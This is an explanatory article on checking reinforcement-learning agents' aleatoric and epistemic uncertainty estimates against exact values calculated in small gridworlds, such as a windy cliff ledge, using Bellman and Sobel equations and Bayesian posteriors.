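# Testing uncertainty estimates in gridworlds whose true dynamics are known and can be changed

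## Gridworlds, the two kinds of uncertainty, and how the true answers are calculated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Some agents predict their future reward and also report separate figures for two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is how far the outcome may differ from the prediction because the world is random, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is how far the prediction itself may be wrong because the agent has seen too little, and it shrinks as data accumulate.

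An agent should respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty, because confusing them may lead it to explore badly or misjudge its risks. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Robaglia and colleagues, 2019) points out that an exploring agent benefits from visiting places where its epistemic uncertainty is high, because it can learn something there, while seeking randomness for its own sake can be harmful. An agent that has to avoid bad outcomes needs to know how random the world is.

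An agent's estimates of its average reward and the spread of that reward are easier to produce than to check. One way to check them is to put the agent in a gridworld, a small artificial world of cells whose rules the experimenter writes down in full. The experimenter can calculate the true average and spread from those rules and compare them with the agent's estimates. The experimenter can also change a rule, recalculate the true values, and see whether the agent's estimates change to match.

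### A decision problem small enough to write down

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of a decision problem in stages. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a discount factor, and a table of transition probabilities, which this field also calls the dynamics. The table has one row for each pair of state and action, listing the possible next states and their probabilities, which add up to one. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), makes later rewards count for less. For example, with γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. There is no discounting when γ is 1.

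A gridworld is an MDP whose states are the cells of a small grid and whose actions are moves between cells. Clements and colleagues used one with two rows of five cells. Every step costs the agent 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 10. One row runs along a cliff, and on this ledge the agent has a 5% chance of being blown off by the wind. The following layout fits their figures:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
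|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| start | windy | windy | windy | goal |

Clements and colleagues do not say how many tiles are windy, so the three in this layout are a reconstruction. The calculations below also assume that the gust comes as the agent steps onto a windy tile, that a fall ends the episode (one run from start to finish), and that γ is 1.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The safe policy goes up, four cells across and down again, while the ledge policy goes straight along the bottom row. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards in one episode, and the value of a state is the average return from that state under a given policy. The safe policy's six steps subtract 6 from the 10 it earns, so its return is 4 in every episode and its value is also 4.

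The trip along the ledge takes only four steps and returns 6 if the agent arrives. There are four possible outcomes, and the probability of each is found by multiplying the chances of surviving or not surviving each gust.

| Outcome on the ledge path | Return | Probability with 5% wind | Probability with 20% wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls at the first windy tile | −1 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| falls at the second | −2 | 0.048 | 0.160 |
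| falls at the third | −3 | 0.045 | 0.128 |
| reaches the goal | 6 | 0.857 | 0.512 |

With 5% wind, these returns average 4.86, so the ledge is better by 0.86 points on average. Their standard deviation, which measures spread around the average, is 2.80. Clements and colleagues report an average of 4.8. The small difference may come from a detail of the rules. For instance, if the agent lost points for one more move before each fall, the average would be 4.72.

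### The two uncertainties in this grid

The 2.80 is the aleatoric uncertainty of the ledge policy at the start cell. Even an agent that knew the wind's exact probabilities could not predict whether its next trip would end at the goal or at the bottom of the cliff. For the safe policy in the same cell, the aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on both the state and the policy. The policy can also add randomness of its own. For example, an agent that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose its path has an average return of 4.43 and a standard deviation of 2.03.

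Suppose an agent does not know the wind and has stepped onto windy tiles 20 times without falling. There may be no wind, in which case the ledge is worth 6. If the wind is 5%, the probability of 20 steps without a fall is about 36%. Even at 10% it is about 12%, and the ledge is then worth only 3.85, less than the safe path. The agent cannot tell from this data which path is better, and this is its epistemic uncertainty. After 2,000 steps onto windy tiles, it would know the wind to within about half a percentage point and the value of the ledge to within about 0.1, but the spread of its returns would still be 2.80.

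Other writers use these terms differently. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points to competing definitions of aleatoric uncertainty that conflate several quantities that can differ. These include the randomness in the data used for evaluation and the uncertainty a model would still have with unlimited data.

In a gridworld, it is natural to define aleatoric uncertainty as the spread of returns in the true MDP, which the experimenter wrote and which generates the agent's data. Epistemic uncertainty is then uncertainty about the value in that MDP.

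### Why ordinary benchmarks cannot check the estimates

Most reinforcement-learning benchmarks are video games or simulators. A researcher can run an agent in one of them to get a score, and can run the same policy many times to get a sample of returns. But the researcher usually doesn't get a table of transition probabilities, because it is only implicit in the program that produces the next frame.

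As the number of episodes grows, the average of the sampled returns slowly approaches the value, and their spread slowly approaches the aleatoric uncertainty. On the ledge path, 100 episodes leave a standard error of about 0.28 in the average, a third of the margin by which the ledge beats the safe path. The researcher would have to repeat the sampling for every state, including those that episodes seldom reach, and again after every change to the rules. Scores are even weaker evidence, because an agent can play well and be badly wrong about how sure it should be.

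Supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, has the same difficulty. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) observe that most benchmarks there judge epistemic estimates by a substitute task, such as spotting inputs unlike the training data. Doing well on such a task doesn't show that an estimate is correct, and even a perfect estimate may not solve the task. They therefore kept real input data but generated the outcomes from random processes they defined, so that they could calculate what the uncertainty should be.

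The choice of substitute also changes the result. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen methods on datasets in which several people had labelled each item, and used the spread of those labels in place of the true probabilities. This made it possible to estimate each predictor's excess error over the best possible predictor, which can't be done with ordinary datasets that have one label per item. Ranking the methods by how well they identified that excess error gave a different order from ranking them by the usual tasks, and some methods were at the top on one criterion and at the bottom on another.

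Benchmarks usually come without a table, but *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) presents BRIDGE, a collection of 155 popular benchmark environments for which a program recovered the full table by listing every state. The researchers used the tables to calculate exact values and found that in about two-thirds of the environments, an agent could act optimally by choosing, at each step, the action that would be best if all later moves were random. They could not have learned this from scores alone. In a gridworld, the experimenter starts with the table and does not have to recover it.

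### Calculating the value

The value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads, averaged over the possible next states. This is the Bellman equation. Written for all states at once it is

v = r + γTv

and solving it for v gives

v = (I − γT)⁻¹ r

Here v is the list of state values, and r is the list of immediate rewards. T is the transition matrix under the chosen policy. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability of going from state i to state j in one step. If the policy is random, T averages over the actions in proportion to how often the policy chooses them. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (Valdettaro and Faisal, 2024) uses the equation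 in this form.

For the ledge policy, only four states matter: the start and the three windy tiles. Being "on" a windy tile means that the agent has survived the gust there. Each of the first three moves reaches the next windy tile with probability 0.95. The remaining 0.05 in each of these rows is the probability of falling, after which the agent gains and loses no more points. The last move, from the third windy tile to the goal, always succeeds and earns 10 points minus the penalty of 1.

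The values are easiest to calculate backwards, starting from the third windy tile, which is worth 9. The second is worth −1 + 0.95 × 9, or 7.55, and the first is worth −1 + 0.95 × 7.55, or 6.17. The start is worth −1 + 0.95 × 6.17, or 4.86, the same value found by listing outcomes.

With no discounting, each entry of the inverse matrix is the average number of visits to a state. An agent that begins at the start visits it once and visits the three windy tiles 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86 times on average. Multiplying these four numbers by the rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 9 and adding the results again gives 4.86.

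The inverse always exists when γ is below 1, but when γ is 1, an agent that could wander forever might have no finite value. For undiscounted episodes that stop at a terminal state, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013) show in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* that the equations for the average return and its spread have a unique solution if, from every state, the policy has some chance of reaching the end within as many moves as there are states. Both paths to the goal meet this condition, but a policy that stepped back and forth between two safe cells would not.

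### Calculating the spread of returns

The second calculation comes from Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and Sobel showed that the variances of the return, like the values, satisfy a linear equation. In the notation used above it is

V = θ + γ²TV, so that V = (I − γ²T)⁻¹ θ

V is the list of variances, one for each state, and θ (theta) is the list of variances that arise from the next step alone. The calculation of θ for a state adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of each possible next state, squares each sum, averages the squares over the next states, and subtracts the square of the present state's value. The discount factor appears squared because halving every return divides the variance by four.

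The equation follows from the law of total variance. The variance of the return is the variance of the expected return given the next state, plus the average variance that remains once the next state is known. The first term, θ, comes from randomness in the next step, and the second, γ²TV, comes from randomness in what happens after it.

At the start of the ledge, the next step leads to a tile worth 6.17 with probability 0.95 and to a fall worth 0 with probability 0.05. The variance from this step alone is 0.95 × 0.05 × 6.17², or 1.81. The full results for the ledge policy follow.

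| State | Reward for the next move | Value | Variance from the next step | Variance of the return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | −1 | 4.86 | 1.81 | 7.85 | 2.80 |
| first windy tile | −1 | 6.17 | 2.71 | 6.36 | 2.52 |
| second windy tile | −1 | 7.55 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 1.96 |
| third windy tile | 9 | 9.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 7.85 at the start is 1.81 + 0.95 × 2.71 + 0.90 × 3.85. The agent is less likely to face the last gust than the earlier ones, but that gust contributes the largest share, 3.47, because the agent has more to lose by then.

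Tamar and colleagues calculate the same number slightly differently. They solve for the average of the squared return, which is 31.51 at the start of the ledge, and subtract the square of the average return, which is 23.66, to get 7.85 again. Because the two methods should agree, using both is a useful check on the experimenter's own code. An error in the supposedly true value would spoil every comparison with it.

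Listing the four outcomes by hand was quicker than either method, but it was possible only because an agent following the ledge policy never returns to a cell it has left. Sobel's numerical example has a loop. The discount factor is 0.5, and the agent starts in a state where one action gives no reward. That action leaves the agent in the same state with probability 0.8 and moves it with probability 0.2 to a state that gives a reward of 10 every period forever, which is worth 20 after discounting. The wait can last any number of periods, so the list of outcomes would be endless. Solving the equations gives a value of 3.33 and a variance of 13.89, or a standard deviation of 3.73. A second action in the same state leads to a steady reward of 1.5 per period, with a value of 3 and a variance of zero.

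The policy must stay fixed while the experimenter makes these calculations. The value equation can be used to search for a better policy by improving the choice in one state at a time, but Sobel gave a counterexample showing that the variance equation cannot reliably be used this way to find a less risky one. If one plan has at least as high a value as another in every state, this remains true when the same first step precedes both. Variance does not have this property, so the search may not end, or may end at the wrong policy. This is no great obstacle for a test of uncertainty estimates, because the experimenter needs only the variance of the policy the agent actually follows.

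A standard deviation also doesn't describe the shape of a distribution. On the ledge, the return is 6 in about 86% of episodes and negative in the rest, so it is never close to the average of 4.86. An agent could report the right standard deviation but a bell-shaped distribution very different from the true one. Sobel gives formulas for the higher moments, which describe how lopsided a distribution is and how heavy its tails are. In a grid this small, the experimenter can also compare the agent's distribution with the full list of outcomes.

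The grid has to be small because, as Valdettaro and Faisal note, the work of inverting the matrix grows with the cube of the number of states. Ten times as many cells take about a thousand times as much work. They found exact calculation worth the computation for the problems they considered, which had fewer than 1,000 states, and a ten-cell grid is well within that range.

### Changing the rules

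Suppose the experimenter raises the wind from 5% to 20%. In the transition table, each 0.95 on the ledge becomes 0.80 and each 0.05 becomes 0.20. The cells, moves and rewards stay the same. The same equations give the ledge an average return of 2.17 and a standard deviation of 3.97. The safe path still returns 4, so it is now the better choice.

The calculation also shows where the best policy changes. If q is the chance of surviving one gust, the average return on the ledge is 10q³ − (1 + q + q² + q³), the expected reward at the goal minus the expected number of steps. This equals 4 when the wind is about 9.2%. To maximize average return, an agent should take the ledge when the wind is below that figure and the safe path when it is above.

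The standard deviation of the return rises with the wind at first and then falls. It is zero without wind, close to its peak at 20%, and down to 2.60 at 50%, which is lower than at 5%. By 50% the agent normally falls, and at 100% it always falls at the first tile and gets a return of −1. An uncertainty estimate that kept rising with the wind would be wrong past the peak, but because it looks sensible at lower wind, an experimenter without the exact figures could easily take it for a good one.

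Other researchers have built grids with the same kind of control. In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, for example, Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022) used a five-by-five gridworld with an adjustable probability of wind. They also left one corner cell out of an agent's training data. Unlike raising the probability of wind, this changes the agent's knowledge without changing the world.

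### One true number for aleatoric uncertainty and none for epistemic

The MDP and the policy together determine exactly one correct value of aleatoric uncertainty for each state. An agent's estimate can be checked against this value regardless of how the agent computed it. At the start of the ledge with 5% wind, the correct value is 2.80, so an agent that reports 1 underestimates the randomness of the world.

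There is no such figure for epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two agents follow the ledge policy in the same grid, one after 20 steps onto windy tiles and the other after 2,000. Both should report an aleatoric uncertainty of 2.80, but their epistemic reports should differ. A third agent that had been given the transition table should report no epistemic uncertainty. The MDP alone does not determine a true amount. Filos and colleagues therefore call epistemic uncertainty "agent-centric", whereas aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the environment.

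Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, had already tied the distinction to two experiments. In the first, the model is fully known, and the decision maker repeatedly starts from the same state and records the returns. They call the variance of these returns the internal variance, which is the quantity in Sobel's equation. In the second, someone repeatedly collects a batch of data, estimates a model from it and calculates the value in that model. The variance of these values is the parametric variance, which depends on the batch size.

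Their example was a mail-order firm that had to decide which customers should get a catalogue. Each customer's purchases were hard to predict, but this variation averaged out over about 1.72 million customers, and the firm cared only about errors in its estimate of the average. Mannor and colleagues split the firm's records into segments and calculated the expected profit from each. The standard deviation of the estimates was roughly 35 cents with about 0.66 million records in a segment, and 16 cents with 16 million, against an expected profit of $5.88. The estimates varied less in the larger segments because there was more evidence about the customers, not because the customers were more predictable.

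The same imbalance appears outside reinforcement learning. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes a test on an artificial curve with regions of low noise, regions of higher noise and gaps without any data. Because the researchers had set the noise themselves, they could compare the aleatoric estimates with it directly. For the epistemic estimates they wrote that "no explicit ground truth exists", so they measured instead whether the estimates rose and fell with the scarcity of data. Estimates that were all ten times too large could still pass that test.

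The experimenter can calculate the agent's actual error in a gridworld, where the true value is known, but this error can't serve as the missing number because an agent can be right by luck. Suppose that after a single trip along the ledge the agent happens to predict the true average return, 4.86. Its error is zero, but it should still be very unsure of the figure, because one trip is nowhere near enough to establish it. As Wizgall and colleagues argue for supervised learning, the learner cannot know that its prediction is correct. A fair standard for the agent's epistemic uncertainty has to take account of the data it had and the other worlds that could have produced them.

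## What an epistemic estimate can be compared with

In a gridworld, an experimenter can compare an agent's epistemic estimate with the agent's actual error, with a figure based on how often the agent has visited a cell, or with the posterior spread of the value. The posterior spread is how much the value varies across the worlds that could have produced the agent's data, weighted by how probable each world is. It is the best of the three because it reflects both the data and how much the remaining uncertainty about the dynamics affects the value, but it depends on an assumption about which worlds were plausible before the agent collected any data.

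### A tile with an unknown chance

A single uncertain step shows how the references differ. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) uses a gridworld with "chance tiles", which push the agent onto a neighbouring tile with probabilities the agent isn't given. Suppose a simpler chance tile ends the episode with a reward of either 1 or 0, and the true probability of getting 1 is 0.8. The tile's value is then 0.8, and the variance of its return is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16.

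The agent knows the two possible payments but not the probability. It starts from a prior, which is how plausible each value of that probability is before any visits. Under a flat prior, every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, which is how plausible each value is afterwards.

With two outcomes, the usual prior is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), because updating it takes only addition. The flat prior is Beta(1, 1). Each visit that yields a reward adds 1 to a, and each visit without one adds 1 to b. The mean is a/(a + b), and the variance is ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)).

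After four payments in five visits, the posterior is Beta(5, 2), with a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.16. On this tile the value equals the probability of a payment, so 0.16 is also the posterior standard deviation of the value. (The variance of the return is also 0.16, but this is a coincidence.) The next table gives the most likely results of five visits, with one over the square root of the number of visits as the count-based figure.

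| Payments in five visits | Chance of this result | Estimated value | Actual error | Count-based figure | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 0.86 | +0.06 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.71 | −0.09 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.57 | −0.23 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.43 | −0.37 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

### Why one error is not enough

Calculating the actual error requires no prior but, as the previous section noted, an agent can be right by luck. After five visits each to this tile, an agent that received three payments has four times the error of one that received five.

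Errors are more informative when the experimenter averages them over many datasets. Across all possible results of five visits to this tile, the average squared error is 0.0237 and the average posterior variance is 0.0235. But for a tile that always gives a reward, the squared error after five visits is 0.0204 and the posterior variance is 0.0153. The two averages are guaranteed to be equal only if the experimenter also averages over true probabilities drawn from the agent's prior.

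*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that, in machine learning generally, a model's uncertainty follows from its own beliefs, while its performance depends on an outside source of truth. The paper criticizes earlier work for treating one as a measure of the other.

### What visit counts leave out

The comparison that takes the least computation is with a count of visits. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, analyse an exploring agent whose epistemic uncertainty about an action in a given state is one over the square root of the number of times it has tried that action there. They prove that the total reward this agent loses while learning is close to the theoretical minimum. The measure also shrinks at the right rate. With a hundred times as many visits it is ten times smaller, as a posterior standard deviation typically is.

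However, a visit count does not reflect the size of the rewards. If the tile gave a reward of 10 instead of 1, the posterior standard deviation after four rewards in five visits would rise from 0.16 to 1.6, while the count-based figure would stay at 0.45. If the tile gave a reward of 1 on every visit, the agent would have nothing to be unsure about, but the count-based figure would still be 0.45.

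A count for one cell also ignores what the agent doesn't know about the cells beyond it. An agent may have stepped onto the ledge a thousand times but always turned back after the first windy tile. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) describes a measure that deals with both problems. It weights each uncertain transition by the estimated value of the state it leads to, so uncertainty about where a step leads matters only if the possible destinations differ in value. It then carries the uncertainty back from later states to earlier ones, much as the Bellman equation does with rewards.

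Luis and colleagues set out to calculate the posterior variance of the value. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) also defines epistemic uncertainty about a value as this variance, and traces the approach to work by Strens in 2000. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that the choice of measure should follow from how errors are penalized, and shows that variance is the right measure when the penalty is the squared error of a single predicted number.

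### Splitting the total variance

Suppose the agent is about to step onto the tile and wants to know how far the payment may be from its prediction. The payment could differ because the agent has the probability wrong, or because the tile is random. The law of total variance, which the previous section applied to the next step of an episode, also separates these two sources:

Var(G) = Var_M(E[G | M]) + E_M(Var[G | M])

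G is the return and M is an MDP drawn from the posterior. The first term is the epistemic variance, which the agent computes by finding the average return in each possible MDP and taking the variance of those averages. The second term is the agent's estimate of the aleatoric variance, which it computes by finding the variance of the return within each possible MDP and averaging those variances.

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) used the same law to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in neural networks. For an outcome of 0 or 1 with unknown probability θ of being 1, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives the epistemic term as the variance of θ and the aleatoric term as the average of θ(1 − θ). With a Beta(a, b) posterior, that average is ab/((a + b)(a + b + 1)).

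The next table applies these formulas to two tiles, starting from the flat prior for each. One tile gives a reward with probability 0.8, and the observed proportion of rewards happens to be exactly 0.8. The other tile always gives a reward.

| Visits | Epistemic variance, tile pays 80% of the time | Aleatoric variance, tile pays 80% of the time | Epistemic variance, tile always pays | Aleatoric variance, tile always pays |
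|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.179 | 0.015 | 0.107 |
| 100 | 0.0016 | 0.162 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| true aleatoric variance | | 0.160 | | 0 |

Before the agent has visited the 80% tile, its aleatoric estimate for that tile is within 5% of the truth, but only by coincidence. The flat prior gives 0.167 for every tile, which matches the true variance only if the tile pays with probability of about 0.21 or 0.79. For the tile that always pays, the true variance is zero, but the starting estimate is still 0.167. Even on the 80% tile, five visits move the estimate further from the truth. A match in one setting is therefore weak evidence, because an experimenter who tested only the 80% tile could credit the agent with knowledge it did not have.

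Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) explain the problem in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They discuss entropy, another measure of uncertainty, but their argument also holds for variance. The agent's aleatoric estimate is an average over its own beliefs, so any ignorance in those beliefs affects it. If a flat prior represents complete ignorance, the agent can conclude only that the true aleatoric uncertainty lies somewhere between zero and the maximum, so reporting a single number overstates what it knows.

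The gridworld of Grau-Moya and colleagues would show this well. They made a friendly and an unfriendly version, and in both, each chance tile pushed the agent onto one particular neighbour with probability 0.999. Before visiting any of these tiles, an agent with flat beliefs about them would give the same estimates in both versions and would greatly overstate their randomness, since they are almost perfectly predictable.

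The flat prior also fails a check that Clements and colleagues used for their own method, which is that all the uncertainty should be epistemic when there is no data. Before the first visit to the chance tile, two-thirds of the total variance is aleatoric. This split comes entirely from the prior, and a different prior passes the check. If the agent is certain that the tile either always gives a reward or never does, and thinks the two equally likely, the epistemic variance is 0.25 and the aleatoric variance is zero.

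### Calculating the posterior spread for a whole grid

A step in a grid often has more than two possible results. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to any number of them, with one parameter for each possible next state. Every observed move adds 1 to the parameter of the state it reached. If each parameter starts at α, the average posterior probability of moving to state j is

(nⱼ + α)/(N + Kα)

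where nⱼ is the number of observed moves to j, N is the number of observed moves in total, and K is the number of possible next states. For example, suppose an action can lead to three cells and has led to them 7, 2 and 1 times. With α at 1, the average probabilities are 8/13, 3/13 and 2/13.

Each state and action has its own Dirichlet distribution. The value of a cell depends on many of them at once, so there is usually no simple formula for its posterior variance. Valdettaro and Faisal estimate it by sampling. Their Algorithm 1 assumes that the rewards are known and the policy is fixed, and works as follows:

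1. Draw a row of transition probabilities from the posterior for every state and action. Together the rows make one complete MDP that could have produced the data.
2. Combine the rows with the policy to get the transition matrix T.
3. Solve the Bellman equation exactly for the values in this MDP.
4. Solve Sobel's equation exactly for the variances of the return in this MDP.
5. Repeat these steps for many sampled MDPs.
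6. For the state of interest, take the variance of the sampled values as the epistemic variance and the average of the sampled variances as the aleatoric variance. The average of the sampled values is the agent's estimate of the value.

Suppose that three draws for the ledge give winds of 2%, 5% and 10%, each the same on all three windy tiles.

| Sampled wind | Value at the start | Variance of the return |
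|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.53 | 3.57 |
| 5% | 4.86 | 7.85 |
| 10% | 3.85 | 12.60 |

The epistemic variance is the variance of the three values, 0.72, and the aleatoric variance is the average of the three variances, 8.01. Three draws are far too few for a real test. With 10,000 draws from a roughly bell-shaped posterior, the standard error of the epistemic variance would be about 1.4% of that variance.

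### Sampled episodes instead of exact solutions

Instead of carrying out steps 3 and 4, the experimenter could run many episodes, or rollouts, in each sampled MDP and record the returns. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021) split the variance this way in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*. Their program chooses when to hand a treatment decision to a human expert, and it reports both uncertainties to help explain that choice. They expected the dynamics to change over time, so they estimated a separate MDP for each time step, and they split the variance of the final reward instead of the whole return. In one run of an artificial environment with eight states, only 0.23 of the total variance of 26.19 was epistemic, so more data would have done little to make the outcome more predictable.

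Episodes in that environment last 15 steps. Rollouts take a lot of computation when episodes can go on indefinitely and the discount factor is close to 1. With γ at 0.999 and rewards of up to 1 per step, the return can be as large as 1,000, and rewards thousands of steps away still matter. Valdettaro and Faisal estimate that each rollout would need on the order of 100,000 steps for an accuracy of 0.001, which is more than their own formula requires. The reward lost by stopping after T steps is at most 1,000 × 0.999ᵀ, which falls below 0.001 at about 13,800 steps and is negligible by 20,000. Even so, solving the equations is much quicker for a grid with a few dozen cells.

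Rollouts can also make the epistemic variance too large. The average of a limited number of returns is noisy, and this noise, which exact solutions avoid, adds to the differences between the sampled MDPs. After 100 visits to the 80% tile, the epistemic variance is 0.0016. If the experimenter ran 100 rollouts in each sampled MDP, the noise would add 0.162/100, or another 0.0016, and the estimate would double. Some of the world's randomness would then appear as ignorance, which is the confusion that the test should detect.

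Sampling a limited number of MDPs still leaves some error. Valdettaro and Faisal give a worst-case formula for how many MDPs are needed, and by that formula an accuracy of 0.001 with 95% confidence would take about seven trillion. The formula is useful for comparing the two methods, but it overestimates the number needed by far too much to use for planning a test.

Luis and colleagues showed how to calculate the posterior variance of the value without sampling whole MDPs. The method is exact if the agent never returns to a state within an episode and its beliefs about different states are independent. Earlier methods of this kind gave only an upper bound. In a small example by Luis and colleagues, the bound was 21.3, but the true posterior variance was 15.7. An experimenter using the bound as the reference would mark a correct agent as overconfident.

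### The choice of prior

The quality of a posterior depends on its prior, most of all when data are scarce. Suppose an agent starts with a flat prior for the wind and walks the whole ledge seven times without falling, taking 21 steps onto windy tiles. If it assumes that the wind is the same on all three tiles, it can pool the 21 steps, and it then estimates the value of the ledge at 5.05, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.84.

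An agent that treats each tile separately, as Valdettaro and Faisal's prior does, has only seven steps of data for each. Its estimate is 3.64, with a standard deviation of 1.08. The safe path is worth 4, so the two agents would choose different paths after identical experiences, even though both applied Bayes' rule correctly.

The estimate also depends on the list of possible next states. If the prior allows moves to ten cells and α is 1, then after seven identical moves the agent still assigns a 53% probability to moves it has never observed. Lowering α to 0.1 reduces this to 11%. Valdettaro and Faisal mention scaling α down in this way as one remedy, and list sensitivity to the prior among the main limitations of their method.

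More data reduces the effect of the prior, but the posterior spread may not show how much of that effect remains. An agent that strongly expects the chance tile to be fair might start from Beta(10, 10). After 80 payments in 100 visits, its posterior standard deviation is 0.039, almost the same as the 0.040 it would have reached from a flat prior. But the agent estimates the value as 0.75 instead of 0.79, so its estimate is wrong by more than one standard deviation. Ma and Lee's analysis has one term for the error from limited data and another for the error from the prior's bias.

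Some researchers object to stating a prior at all. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car whose mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg. Without further information, they argue, nothing justifies calling some masses in that range more probable than others. They instead replace each unknown probability with a set of possible ones, often an interval, and calculate the best and worst cases. If the wind on the ledge lies somewhere between zero and 10%, the value lies between 3.85 and 6. These bounds are correct and need no prior, but they give no standard deviation to compare with the agent's. An experimenter who derives the interval from data also has to choose how cautious to be.

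In a gridworld, the experimenter can answer this objection by drawing the true probabilities at random from the stated prior. The prior is then correct by construction, and a 90% posterior interval should contain the true value in 90% of such worlds. This works for an agent that uses the same prior, but many agents have no explicit prior, including those that estimate their uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks. If such an agent's estimate differs from the posterior spread, the experimenter should repeat the calculation with other reasonable priors before concluding that the estimate is wrong.

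## Varying the data and the noise to see how the estimates respond

A simple way to test an agent's uncertainty estimates is to change the amount of data or the randomness of the world and check whether each estimate responds correctly. More data should bring the epistemic estimate closer to zero and the aleatoric estimate closer to its true value. Changing the noise should usually change both estimates, but more noise does not always raise them. In 2021, one method gave convincing results in two small grids. In 2024, a group that included researchers from the same laboratory varied the amount of data and found that the method's epistemic estimate ended up small even when there was very little data.

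### Stating the correct response beforehand

The experimenter keeps the policy fixed, changes one thing at a time, and writes down what each estimate should do before running the agent.

| Change | Correct epistemic estimate | Correct aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|
| more data from every cell the policy can reach | falls towards zero | approaches the true value from above or below |
| more data from one cell only | levels off above zero if other cells still matter | changes with what the agent learns about that cell |
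| different wind, same number of observations | moves to the recalculated posterior spread | moves towards the recalculated standard deviation |

The policy has to stay fixed because both uncertainties depend on it. On the ledge with 5% wind, an agent that switched from the safe path to the ledge path as its data grew would have to raise its aleatoric estimate from 0 to 2.80, even though the wind stayed the same. Valdettaro and Faisal tested the policy that would be best if the observed frequency of each move were its true probability. A policy chosen this way can change with the data, so an experimenter should choose the policy once and use it for every dataset.

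A correct aleatoric estimate can change as the data grow, so a test should not require it to stay constant. On the chance tile that always gives a reward, for example, a correct Bayesian agent's estimate of aleatoric variance falls from 0.167 to 0.010 over 100 visits. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) describes a similar test in supervised learning, with each model retrained on seven amounts of data, from 1% to 100% of the full set. Every model's aleatoric estimate rose with the amount of data, and the paper counted this as a failure. In a gridworld, the experimenter can check whether such a rise moves the estimate toward the true value or away from it.

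We can also predict how fast the epistemic estimate should fall. Ma and Lee prove that, under a Dirichlet prior, the posterior variance of a transition shrinks at a rate between 1/n and 1/n², where n is the number of observations. The faster rate applies when an action always leads to the same place. Going from 100 to 1,000 observations cuts the variance by a factor of ten on the tile that gives a reward 80% of the time (from 0.0016 to 0.00016), and by a factor of about 95 on the tile that always gives one (from 0.000094 to 0.000001).

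The prediction also has to specify where the new data come from. Suppose an agent has a separate flat prior for each of the three windy tiles on the ledge. Before it has any data, the posterior standard deviation of the value at the start is 1.07. The agent then steps onto the first windy tile thousands of times, always turning back afterwards, and learns that the wind there is 5%. The standard deviation rises to 1.72, because the agent will probably survive the first tile and the value at the start therefore depends more on the other two, where the wind is still unknown.

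No amount of extra data from the first tile would reduce the 1.72. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more data of the same kind would remove from the kind that only data from elsewhere would remove. An experimenter who expected every increase in data to lower the estimate at the start would mark a correct agent as wrong.

### Why smaller datasets should be subsets of larger ones

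Valdettaro and Faisal made each smaller dataset a subset of every larger one, so that a larger dataset always contained more information. If the experimenter draws the datasets independently, a larger one can contain less information about a particular cell.

Suppose a grid has 80 cell-action pairs, and each observation shows the result of one pair picked at random. On average, a dataset of 100 observations misses about 23 of the pairs, and a dataset of 200 misses about six. But if the two datasets are independent, an average of about five pairs will appear only in the smaller one. The correct uncertainty about those pairs is higher with 200 observations than with 100, so a graph of the agent's estimates would have bumps unrelated to the agent's quality.

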